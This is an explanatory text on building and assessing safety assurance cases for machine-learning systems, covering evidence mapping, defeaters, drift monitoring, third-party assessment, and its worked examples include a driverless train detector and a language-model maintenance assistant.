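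To trace backward, the assessor starts with each result and looks for the claim it supports. The speed test in row 5 measures how many images the detector processes per second, but no requirement covers speed. Someone probably had a reason to run the test, since a slow detector could make the train brake too late. In that case, the table is missing a hazard, and the team has to add it and work out how fast the detector must be. The test may instead be left over from an earlier design, in which case the team can remove it.

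To find both faults, the assessor needs to trace forward from hazards and backward from results. A forward trace would miss row 5, which has no hazard, and a backward trace would miss row 3, which has no result. Neither trace would find a hazard that nobody listed or tested.

Tracing by hand is slow in a large case. Yu and colleagues mention an air traffic control safety case of more than 500 pages that refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of such cases may have to search for the argument, and some comment mainly on the presentation. If the team keeps its mapping in a database, ordinary software can list the empty cells immediately, leaving the assessor more time to read the reports.

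### A complete row can still be unsound

Row 2 passes in both directions, but this shows only that someone linked the report to the claim. Suppose the report gives a score of 0.88, which is above the threshold. The assessor then finds that visibility was at least 500 metres in every test image, although the operational design domain (ODD) allows the train to run when visibility is only 100 metres. The detector passed a genuine test, but that test did not include the dense fog covered by the claim.

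One way to catch such errors is a method called iTest, which Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, include in their survey of ways to assess confidence. The reviewer isolates each step of the argument and asks four questions about it:

| Question | Answer for row 2 |
|---|---|
| Is the syntax proper? | Yes, the claim and the result are clear statements |
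| Are the premises acceptable? | Yes, the detector did score 0.88 |
| Is the reasoning acceptable? | No, success in light fog says little about dense fog |
| Is saying yes to the conclusion justified? | No |

The team can test the detector in dense fog, or it can narrow the claim to light fog. If it narrows the claim, it also has to change the ODD, so that the train does not run in dense fog.

A table with a single column for "passed" would hide this problem. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a record for AI systems that separates the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to deploy. For row 2, the result would be a pass, the evidence would be inadequate for the claim, and the decision might be to run the train only in light fog. Srivastava warns that even a record that satisfies all the proposed rules "is not thereby safe". The rules are untested, and the paper lists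 seven hypotheses about them for others to check.

### The wrong kind of evidence

More fog images would repair row 2, but in some cases more evidence doesn't help because it is the wrong kind. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, calls this the evidence-type gap. The paper examines methods for explaining why a self-driving system behaved as it did. Safety standards such as ISO/PAS 8800 call for a chain of cause and effect from a triggering condition to dangerous behaviour, but SHAP, the most common explanation method in driving research, produces a list of features ranked by how much each contributed to a prediction.

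In one example, a car approaches a stop signal at low speed, and the researchers alter the brightness of the camera images. The planned path then deviates by 32 metres. SHAP ranks the change in brightness only eighth among the possible explanations, behind features that describe the scenario and the shape of the path.

In a simplified example, a change in brightness makes the system misread the signal, which changes the shape of the path, which in turn makes the path end in the wrong place. The shape is the last link in this chain, so it predicts the deviation best and gets a high score, while the change in brightness that caused the problem gets a low one. The list also does not show which feature affected which, and several different chains could produce the same ranking. A more accurate SHAP calculation would produce a more accurate list but would not add this information.

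The theory behind this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three kinds of question:

- **Association:** What does observing X suggest about Y? Cars with their wipers on tend to have longer braking distances.
- **Intervention:** What happens to Y if someone changes X? Switching on the wipers on a dry day does not make the braking distance longer.
- **Counterfactual:** What would Y have been in this particular case if X had been different? Would this car have stopped in time if the road had been dry?

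E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to be x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average if someone sets X to x. These averages differ in the wiper example because rain causes both the wiping and the longer braking distance. An assessor can use SHAP to answer questions about association. With a structural causal model, which represents causes and effects as a diagram with arrows and equations, the assessor can also answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals, provided that the arrows are right.

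Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria for evidence from AMLAS and three car standards, and divided them among seven lifecycle stages. They then scored six explanation methods on each criterion, with 2 points if the method's type of output satisfies it, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it cannot. Two of the methods are causal. The other four are SHAP, a method that highlights parts of an image, one that looks for small changes to the input that would alter the output, and written reasons from the driving model itself. The gap is the difference between the best causal and the best non-causal score, as a share of the maximum:

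| Stage | Best causal method | Best other method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 62% |
| Data management | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Incident investigation | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| The four other stages | | | None in favour of causal methods |

The best causal and non-causal methods tie at the safety requirements, verification and runtime monitoring stages. Written reasons score higher than the causal methods at the model development stage.

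These results depend on how one reads the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues interpret "causal" in Pearl's sense, although an engineer might take it to mean a well-reasoned account of what went wrong. They acknowledge that causal methods would have less of an advantage under other readings. They also identify five criteria that go beyond the wording of the standards, all in the three stages where causal methods score highest. Nobody outside the team has scored the methods yet.

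The scores also don't measure whether a method's output is correct. A causal diagram gets full marks for containing arrows, even if they point the wrong way. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore tried three of the methods on an NVIDIA driving model, using 1,996 recorded driving clips and seven types of disturbance. Their fitted causal model linked brightness, darkness and image noise to deviations in the path, but it missed fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors. With a looser significance level, it also linked fog. When they tried to infer the root cause from later signals, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common cause.

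Simply comparing the disturbed clips with the undisturbed ones showed an effect for all seven types of disturbance. Priyadershi and colleagues treat this comparison as correlational, but it seems to be stronger evidence than that. The researchers introduced the disturbances themselves and used the same clips, so the comparison is an intervention in Pearl's sense. It shows that fog changes the path and by how much, but not the steps in between. When a team can create a condition in a test, such a comparison may be better evidence than a fitted causal model.

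An assessor can still use a ranked list as a lead. SHAP placed the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the failures that the model's written reasons did not reveal. If a team offers a causal diagram instead, the assessor should ask how it checked the arrows.

### Levels of evidence

Evidence of the right kind can still be weak. Medicine ranks types of study by strength, and *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI, with two scales. One covers internal validity, or whether the model's behaviour results from its intended design, and the other covers external validity, or whether that behaviour holds up in real use. The examples in the table are not from the paper.

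| Level | Type of evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | A metric on a particular dataset | The track detector's score on its test images |
| I2 | Checks that data, model and objectives remain consistent during development | A review of the links between safety requirements and datasets |
| I3 | Formal or structural analysis | A proof that light fog cannot change a classification |
| I4 | A combined analysis of performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty | A study of whether training for fog worsens results for some pedestrians |
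| E1 | Simulated or synthetic tests | Emergency braking in a driving simulator |
| E2 | Standard benchmarks | A score on a public set of street scenes |
| E3 | Tests in realistic conditions | Staged obstacles on a real railway line |
| E4 | Tests that connect the model's inner workings to its behaviour in use | An analysis of what the detector relied on during a trial run |
| E5 | Long-term monitoring in operation | A year of incident reports |

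An assessor could add these levels to each row of a mapping. If a claim about real roads has only E1 evidence, as in the SMIRK braking system, the weakness would be obvious.

The levels rank types of evidence, not individual studies, so a careful simulation could be more informative than a monitor that misses most failures. E5 evidence does not exist before release, when the assessor most needs to decide. Maghool and Ceravolo designed the scales for detecting bias and call them a first attempt. They mention a level I5 that is missing from their table.

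Srivastava also uses the labels I1 to I3, but to rate how independent the evidence is of the developers. Another scale grades how well a team has shown that a safeguard works. These ratings are useful to record, but an assessor who sees only "I3" in a file can't tell whether it means a mathematical proof or an independent test.

### Working through a defeater

The light fog in row 2 is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, although the claim could still be true. A recording of the detector losing the track in dense fog would be a rebutting defeater, because it would be evidence that the claim is false.

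Many published defeaters are too vague to act on. According to Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, several amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, and turned these into a standard card with six questions. One of their examples concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and has to avoid other aircraft:

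| Question | Entry, shortened |
|---|---|
| What? | The claim is that the drone reliably identifies all nearby airborne hazards. When its sensors disagree, it can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". |
| Why? | The argument assumes that several sensors provide redundancy, but poorly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors. Evasive manoeuvres came late in two of eight test flights. |
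| Who? | Specialists in safety, machine perception and flight regulations |
| When? | In glare near the horizon or under partial cloud; in 15% of 100 test missions |
| Where? | In the software that combines the sensor readings, during daytime flights |
| How? | Keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Some aircraft cannot do this, and some risk of missing other aircraft remains. |

An assessor can use the card to check whether the response matches the problem. Keeping the camera away from the sun should reduce glare, but the card also lists radar clutter, partly hidden objects and poor calibration as causes, which this response does not address. The claim about "all" hazards therefore still lacks support. The team could run separate tests for radar clutter and calibration errors, or restrict the claim and the flights to conditions in which the sensor readings agree.

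The assessor should also ask the team for the total time between detection and action. According to the full card, delays of more than 1.5 seconds violated a 2-second limit on that time, but a delay of 1.6 seconds would not exceed the limit on its own. The card marks the defeater as open, which seems right.

Engineers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should increase confidence in an argument. Diemert and colleagues describe one view in which it only restores the confidence held before the defeater was raised, and another in which confidence should increase because the argument has survived a challenge. One method based on the second view reports the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, such as "3 out of 4". A team could raise that to "9 out of 10" by adding and resolving six trivial defeaters while the serious one stays open. Gohar and colleagues call this kind of manipulation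 "defeater hacking". Their card asks for the severity of each defeater, which makes trivial additions easier to notice but does not prevent them.

Teams also have few real examples to learn from. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts known defeaters into seven broad categories, but a search of two decades of papers, together with some of the researchers' own work, yielded only six safety arguments. Gohar and colleagues have published twelve further cards from seven systems but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers.

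### Can a number express confidence?

Some methods also calculate a probability that the top claim is true. The assessor assigns a probability to each item at the bottom of the argument, and a formula combines them. Suppose a claim needs ten subclaims to be true, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they all depend on the same dataset and are either all true or all false, the probability is 95%. The assessor may have no good way to choose between these assumptions, even though the choice affects the result more than most of the evidence does.

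Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway had little success reproducing published examples of such methods, and that some of the results were implausible. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. The practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed also preferred qualitative methods.

### Language models as reviewers

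A language model might help if review is slow and requires expertise. Yu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed four published assurance cases on each of the four steps in the GSN standard. The researchers tried three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5.

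The models did best when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a sample review. With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1's reviews were detailed but only moderately helpful to someone trying to improve the case, averaging about 1.2 for informativeness, 1.9 for coherence and 2.7 for usefulness.

The safety case for a drug infusion pump contains two different goals labelled G3. One, that the design controls the risk of giving too much of the drug, has no supporting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 identified this gap and suggested suitable tests. Gemini also reported the other G3, about giving too little, as unsupported, although it has evidence. All four models sometimes missed unsupported goals, which a simple program can find reliably in a well-structured file. The models also flagged problems with external documents they had never received.

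The models also scored the assurance cases themselves, and agreed very little with one another. Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. This probably overstates the disagreement, because kappa treats the difference between scores of 2 and 3 the same as the difference between 1 and 5, and the models' average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75.

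All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also had no complete list of the faults in the four cases, so they could not calculate what share the models found, and using newer models would not fix this. A better test would plant known faults, as in the five-row table, and count both the faults found and the false alarms.

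### Third-party assessment

A human assessor from outside the company has no product to defend, but depends on the company for information. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed a procedure for such assessments at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessor interviews people in every role, from managers to end users, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then grades each part of the lifecycle twice, once for the process and once for the outcome, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system receives one of four ratings:

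1. The assessor did not get enough access.
2. The system falls short of basic expectations.
3. The system meets basic expectations, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system follows best practice.

The separate rating for poor access is useful because it keeps a lack of evidence from looking like a pass.

The researchers tried the procedure on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation on the procedure and asked for their opinions.

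The interviews uncovered problems that no test of a finished model would reveal. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not consulted the intended users enough, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user had no way to find out how the tool affected people who needed housing. Kim and colleagues conclude that an early assessment may be the most valuable, because problems are then cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

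The pilots provide much less evidence about whether the procedure can judge a system's performance. The researchers collected no data, test results or documents from either system, and a real assessment with so little evidence would presumably get the lowest rating on their own scale. They had also designed the procedure they were applying, and had used the tagging tool to develop it. They describe their evidence as exploratory and say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years.

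Companies may also refuse to take part. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment. Even when a company agrees, access can vary, so the assessor's report should state how much access the assessor had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing a system mainly from the outside. The next level takes at least several months and includes samples of the training and testing logs.

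### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Critics object to assurance cases altogether because engineers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for support. This could encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic. The usual example is the Nimrod Review, a British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. Its 2009 report found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the fleet had flown for decades. Diemert and colleagues, who are sympathetic to assurance cases, agree that confirmation bias has contributed to severe accidents.

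*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the framework of the same name, acknowledges the danger. It considers outside reviewers a good defence but notes that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. The driverless train's TÜV assessors, for example, started late. The manifesto therefore calls for developers to search for defeaters throughout the project and document the search, as they already do for hazards. They should also consider counterclaims, and can write a counter-case arguing that the top claim is false.

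A counterclaim for row 2 is that the detector fails in dense fog. Suppose the test contains only light fog, so a detector that works in all fog has a 99% chance of passing and one that fails in dense fog has a 97% chance. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02, so a pass hardly favours the claim over the counterclaim. A team that looked only for supporting evidence would see only that the detector passed comfortably.

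This is a good answer to the charge of confirmation bias if people search seriously for defeaters. But developers who believe their product is safe may choose weak defeaters without meaning to mislead. Giving the counter-case to a separate team would help. Confirmation bias is not unique to assurance cases, since a confident team can fill in a checklist just as uncritically.

Only empirical evidence can show whether assurance cases help reviewers find faults. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, whose most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, defeaters and checklists. The practitioners also complained about extra work, poor guidance and subjective results. The interviews show what some engineers do, but not whether it works, and the researchers recruited the participants from their own professional networks.

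In a direct test, researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence with the same planted faults, presented to one group as an assurance case and to the other as an ordinary set of reports. The researchers would then compare the faults found, the false alarms and the time taken. The studies of defeater cards, language models and third-party assessment do not make this comparison. To measure confirmation bias as well, the researchers could ask half of each group to support the safety claim and the other half to refute it.

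## What happens to the mapping when the system or its surroundings change?

Evidence describes a particular product at a particular time. A fog test evaluates one version of the model against one version of the labels, in conditions from one operational design domain (ODD). If any of these changes, the test report is still an accurate record of the test, but it may no longer support the claim about the train in service.

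Learned systems are likely to change often. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, give three reasons to update a model after release: operators discover anomalies, the surroundings change, or a new law requires more test cases.

### Three changes to one train

Suppose the team behind the driverless train's track detector makes one of these changes:

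- It corrects the labelling guideline and relabels its test images, but leaves the model alone.
- It retrains the model on the same data.
- It keeps the model but adds a mountain line with tunnels and heavy snow.

The table shows the effect on six items of evidence in an invented mapping.

| Evidence | Relabelled test images | Retrained model | New mountain line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD specification | Valid | Valid | Revise |
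| Label audit report | Repeat | Valid | Valid for the old images |
| Log of the split between training and test data | Valid | Valid | Update when new images arrive |
| Fog test report | Recalculate the score | Repeat | Valid for the old lines |
| Processing speed test | Valid | Valid if the network's design and the hardware stay the same | Valid, but the requirement may change |
| Drift monitor test | Valid | Repeat if the monitor uses the model's activations | Repeat |

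Relabelling is the change that takes the least work to handle. The detector's outputs don't change, so if the team stored them, it only has to compare them with the new labels. The score may now miss its threshold even though nothing on the train has changed. If the training labels have the same flaw, the team has to correct those too and retrain the model.

After retraining, the evidence about the data is still valid, but almost every result about the model is out of date. The new model can be better on average and still fail in cases the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old model missed the track in 20 of 1,000 test images and the new one misses it in 15. If the old model handled 10 of those 15 correctly, the update has fixed 15 failures and introduced 10 new ones. The team therefore needs a regression test, which compares the two versions case by case. Röhrig reports from the TÜV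 assessment of the train that developers often cannot fix a dangerous failure found in testing without causing unwanted side effects. The project added a section to its safety report for such failures.

Repeating tests on recorded images mostly takes computing time. Braking tests take more work to repeat, because a new model may brake at a different moment and change what the camera sees next, which a recording of the old run cannot show.

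Moving to the mountain line doesn't invalidate the old results, but it limits where they apply. The team also has to reconsider any hazards it left out, such as snow-covered track, because they seemed irrelevant on a lowland line. If trains run faster on the new line, the detector may have to process images faster than the speed test required.

The team can find the affected rows only if it has recorded the versions of the dataset, model and ODD behind each result. Zeller and colleagues propose a "consistency layer" that stores model parameters, data and evidence together. bridgefield's *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* describes a related platform that evaluates models reproducibly and digitally signs the reports. The signature shows that nobody has altered a report, but the report may still cover an earlier version of the model.

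### How a drift detector works

The surroundings can also change without anyone deciding to change them. A drift detector looks for this by comparing the inputs in operation with the training inputs. In a simple version, the team sorts images by brightness:

| Brightness | Training images | Images from one day in November | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Medium | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
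| Bright | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

Half the sum of the differences is 20 points, or 0.20, which is the share of images that would have to change category for the two distributions to match. A real detector might compare many features or the network's activations, but it still needs a distance measure and a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and 1% of ordinary days exceed it by chance. A fleet of 50 trains, each checked once a day, would then produce a false alarm about every two days. That is tolerable if an engineer only has to look at some images, but if each alarm takes a train out of service, false alarms are expensive and staff may start to ignore the alarms. Hourly checks would find a change sooner, but they would also cause more false alarms, because an hour at dusk always looks different from the training average.

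A missed shift can be more dangerous. If 2% of images now show something new and the rest are as before, the distance can rise by at most 0.02, far below the threshold. The detector could lose the track in half of those images without triggering an alarm. Lowering the threshold to catch such a small shift would produce alarms on many ordinary days.

The size of a shift is also a poor measure of its effect on safety. In this example, darker November images set off the alarm, but the track detector may still work well on them. An alarm is a reason to test the detector on the new images, and its absence is only weak evidence that the detector still works.

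### Unusual inputs and unsafe outputs

Zeller and Schnitzer separate two tasks for a monitor on the train: identifying significant changes in the inputs and detecting a significant loss of performance. Detecting a loss of performance is closer to the safety claim but harder, because a person or another system has to supply the correct answer.

People can find errors by labeling a sample of images from operation, but this is too slow to prevent an imminent collision. For that, the train needs a check on each output, such as comparing the camera's result with the lidar's or rejecting a track that appears to jump sideways between two frames. Such checks miss errors that both sensors share and errors that look plausible.

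A monitor can also look for individual inputs unlike the training data. Meller and colleagues say it is difficult to tell a relevant unfamiliar object from unfamiliar background. Weiß and colleagues describe PROWL, a method developed in the project that detects objects outside the ODD without labelled examples of them. But an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output. In the SMIRK braking system, the anomaly detector rejected many images of a construction worker whom the pedestrian network had recognised.

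A monitor's log can be evidence in an assurance case, but a year without alarms supports a claim about the train only if earlier tests showed that the monitor would have raised an alarm if something had gone wrong.

### Valet parking and changing confidence

An input can be within the ODD and still make the evidence less convincing. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) try to calculate this effect while a car is driving. Their example is automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off area and it parks itself. The car must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving.

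The method links weather and other conditions to the safety case in four steps:

1. Engineers list what the car has to be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and which conditions affect each ability.
2. They analyse a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and use a fault tree to trace it back to measurable conditions. These include rain, fog, lighting and speed. Each gets numerical boundaries, so rain of 0.77 cm per hour or more counts as heavy.
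3. They turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which tables give the probability of each event for every combination of its causes. Experts fill in the tables at first, and simulation data can refine them.
4. They add nodes for the completeness of the data, the model's uncertainty and the adequacy of the tests. The results give a confidence score for three items of evidence in the safety case.

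Monte Carlo dropout measures the model's uncertainty by running the same image through the network several times with different neurons switched off at random. If the answers vary a lot, the model is uncertain.

On the road, the car feeds the conditions it observes into the network, which updates the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence is adequate with probability 0.95 in dry weather and 0.60 in heavy rain, and that it rains heavily 10% of the time. Before the car observes the weather, confidence in the evidence is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915. Once the car detects heavy rain, confidence drops to 0.60, and the car could slow down or stop. This confidence score is more useful than a plain drift alarm because it depends on conditions that the hazard analysis has linked to danger.

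Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance tested the method only in a demonstration in CARLA, a driving simulator. A script changed the weather while the car drove, and the software calculated confidence scores. The researchers did not compare the scores with the detector's actual errors, so it is unknown whether the error rate differs between scores of 0.60 and 0.80.

Some of the inputs are also doubtful. Data completeness is measured as the share of samples that show relevant scenarios, so adding a thousand near-copies of one rainy scene would raise it. The researchers used simulation data to refine the ODD's boundaries, but the rules they published conflict. One excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another, which can apply in the same lighting, fog and sun angle, allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy.

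### From an incident to a revised argument

Monitors can detect only the problems that someone thought to monitor, so the team can also learn from incidents. After an incident, the team can look for the cause in its hazard list. If the hazard is missing, the team adds a row for it. If the hazard is there, the requirement was too weak, the evidence was poor or the train left the conditions in which the evidence applied, and each of these needs a different correction.

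Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their argument templates for autonomous systems, also recommend using incident reports to check assumptions about how often hazards occur. A corrected rate can change a requirement even if the product stays the same. In the blocked-lane example from BMW's framework, the car met the scenario once in 50 hours and was allowed to fail in at most 5 of 10 million encounters. If road records showed one encounter every 10 hours, the limit would fall to 1 in 10 million, and the old test results might no longer be good enough. Bloomfield and colleagues also want systems to log enough data for an investigation, which developers have to plan before an incident.

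*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lifecycle for the safety argument itself. A team starts from a general template, adapts it to the product during development, and maintains it after release. Maintenance relies on safety performance indicators, metrics with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds in operation.

Their example is an automated truck that must not operate in heavy snowfall. One claim is that the truck detects snowfall correctly, and a suitable indicator is the share of snowfalls it misses. If this exceeds the threshold, the team investigates the cause and may respond in several ways:

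- It recalibrates the indicator or the assumptions behind it.
- It changes the truck's sensors or restricts its ODD, and revises the argument to match.
- It corrects the general template, so that future projects do not repeat the mistake.

The example has a gap of the last kind. The template covers recognising that the truck has left its ODD, but omits the claim that the truck then manoeuvres to reach a safer state.

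Recalibration is the riskiest response, because a team under pressure could raise the threshold until the violation disappears. An assessor should ask for a reason for the new threshold that would have been convincing before the violation. The indicator is also hard to measure. A truck cannot count the snowfalls it fails to detect, so the team would need another source, such as weather stations. Loba and colleagues illustrate the lifecycle with a small argument and have no data from trucks in operation.

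### Continuous development in safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project tried to build such updates into the development process. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, joins the development and operation of a model in a largely automated loop. Zeller and colleagues add safety work to this loop. A changed model passes through these steps:

1. The team tests the model alone.
2. It combines the model with the other software and tests both in simulation.
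3. It repeats the tests on the train's hardware with real sensors.
4. It tests the system on the track, at first in "shadow mode", in which the system processes real data but does not control the train.
5. An independent assessor reviews the safety case.
6. The train enters service, and the team monitors it and collects data for the next version.

According to Meller and colleagues, every change to the model or data has to go through the whole process immediately, and software updates the affected parts of the safety case. They report that the project showed how to keep the safety analyses and test results consistent after a model change. This partly answers a question Zeller and colleagues had left open about how to adapt a safety case automatically. Zeller and colleagues also asked how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system, which is harder because it requires judging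 what the change could have affected.

Consistent documents can still describe an inadequate product. Röhrig reports that the obstacle detection did not yet perform well enough for its intended use, and that the safety case's weak points included the choice of thresholds and the representativeness of the tests. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* adds that the system did not reach its required range of 600 metres.

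Later projects have moved closer to real operation. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) describes a demonstration in Berlin on 8 September 2026, for which Siemens Mobility fitted the technology to one of its Mireo trains. DLR's *RemODtrAIn project launch* describes a project that builds on safe.trAIn but uses AI obstacle detection to support remote control of trains in depots. Siemens also plans to test the obstacle detection in daily operation on Berlin's S-Bahn, with vehicle testing and validation scheduled for 2028.

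### Frequent updates and independent reassessment

Railway companies traditionally update safety-critical software only every few months or years, because reassessment takes so long. SafeTRANS, a German association for transport safety, points out that continuous development leaves the assessor without a fixed end product.

Frequent updates also limit what a team can learn from operation. Suppose 50 trains each run 18 hours a day without a dangerous failure. After a year, the team can claim with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once in about 110,000 hours. If it replaces the model every month, it can claim only less than once in about 9,000 hours for each version. To count hours from earlier versions, it would have to argue that the new model is at least as safe.

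Bloomfield and colleagues note that leaving a critical flaw in place may be more dangerous than releasing an update that is not fully certified, and they advise investigating both options. They also suggest releasing changes in stages and defining in advance which changes are acceptable.

ADSO's *Schlussbericht*, the final report of a project on vehicle software, is more optimistic. It concludes from four industrial use cases that safe continuous development is possible, with less work on safety evidence and faster releases. The TÜV assessors' experience suggests that learned components will be harder, because Röhrig and TÜV NORD both found that assessing them involves less checking against rules and more individual expert judgement. The railway software standard EN 50716 advises against AI at every safety integrity level, so a developer who uses it anyway has to justify the decision for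 the particular application. Software cannot easily speed up that kind of review the way it speeds up repeated testing.

Another option is to assess the process that produces the updates. SafeTRANS cites a new United Nations regulation on automated driving that sets requirements for manufacturers' processes as well as for the vehicles. For the train, an assessor might approve in advance any retrained version that keeps the same network design and ODD, passes every test and misses no one the previous version detected. The mountain line would still need a separate assessment.

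Such approval would depend heavily on the software that trains the models and generates the reports. A fault in that software could damage a model and also hide the damage. According to both TÜV organisations, safe.trAIn did not examine whether its tools were reliable enough for this role.

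## Does the method work for general-purpose models and agents?

The driverless train's developers labelled their own images and trained their own detector. Many products now start from a general-purpose model, such as Google's Gemini, which another company has trained for a wide range of tasks. The company that builds the product, called the integrator, adds instructions, documents and software tools. If the model can use these tools to carry out a task in several steps, the product is an agent.

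Suppose a railway builds a maintenance assistant in this way. Technicians describe a fault, and the assistant finds the procedure in the company's manuals, orders parts and files work orders. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes how such an assistant could fail by retrieving an outdated procedure and presenting it as current. If the technician follows it, a train could leave the depot with a badly repaired brake, even though each component may seem to work on its own.

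### Four assumptions behind the mapping

| Assumption | Driverless train | Maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The task is defined | Mark the track in an image | Answer whatever technicians ask |
| There is an operational design domain (ODD) | Certain lines, speeds and weather | Any wording, combined with changing manuals and tools |
| The team can inspect the training data | Inspectors sample the labels | The supplier publishes a summary |
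| Tests resemble use | Recorded images and staged obstacles | The supplier may replace the model after the test |

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers train general-purpose models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what the models can do. The integrator can define a narrower task and block other requests, but the model keeps abilities that the task doesn't need.

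The integrator can restrict who uses the assistant and which manuals and tools it has. These restrictions belong in the operational design domain (ODD) because the model's behaviour depends on them. The wording of users' requests is harder to specify than weather, since nobody can list all the ways a technician might describe a fault.

**Training data.** In the 2023 list of 24 AI hazards, 20 of the 40 combinations of hazard and stage fall in data preparation and modelling, which the supplier mostly controls. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* shows what an integrator might learn about these stages. It lists broad kinds of data, such as instructions paired with responses, and says that Google removed duplicates and filtered the data for safety and quality. An integrator cannot use this to audit the labels. The stages missing from the integrator's evidence can matter a lot for safety.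 *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* identifies supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, as a "high leverage place to intervene".

The integrator should keep these hazards in its mapping and mark them as lacking evidence. It can ask the supplier for records, or test for a hazard's effects without knowing its cause.

According to Lee and colleagues, suppliers may update a model without notice, so the integrator's test report may describe a model no longer in use. A contract that fixes the version would help. Otherwise, the integrator can rerun tests regularly, but it would learn of a change only after technicians had started using the new model.

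### Instructions as a source of hazards

SimLingo is a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model that follows instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) examines the hazards this adds. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

The researchers begin with the car industry's usual hazard analysis, in which engineers consider how each function could fail in different driving situations. One of SimLingo's functions is to reject dangerous instructions, and they consider nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They then add "safe events", which describe what happens when the car follows a safe instruction. They use the results in two argument patterns in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions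 and the other for the claim that it accepts suitable ones.

A safety case needs to show that the car accepts safe instructions as well as rejecting dangerous ones, because a car that ignored every instruction would also reject all the dangerous ones. Yu and colleagues want SimLingo to accept safe instructions mainly so that it reaches its destination without too many penalty points in the simulator. On a real road, accepting them would also matter for safety, for instance if a passenger smelled smoke and told the car to stop.

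Yu and colleagues built a partial safety case for SimLingo in the CARLA simulator. To link the hazards to evidence, they broke each goal down by driving situation and searched the system's documentation for evidence to support the lowest-level goals. They ran no new tests, so they don't report how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions.

To measure this, testers would have to label each combination of instruction and situation as safe or dangerous, because "turn left" may be safe at an empty intersection and dangerous in front of a lorry. To show with 95% confidence that the car obeys at most 1% of dangerous instructions in each situation, they would need 299 failure-free tests per situation, or 2,691 in total. These tests would still cover only the kinds of wording the testers had thought of. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work.

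### Templates for a changing product

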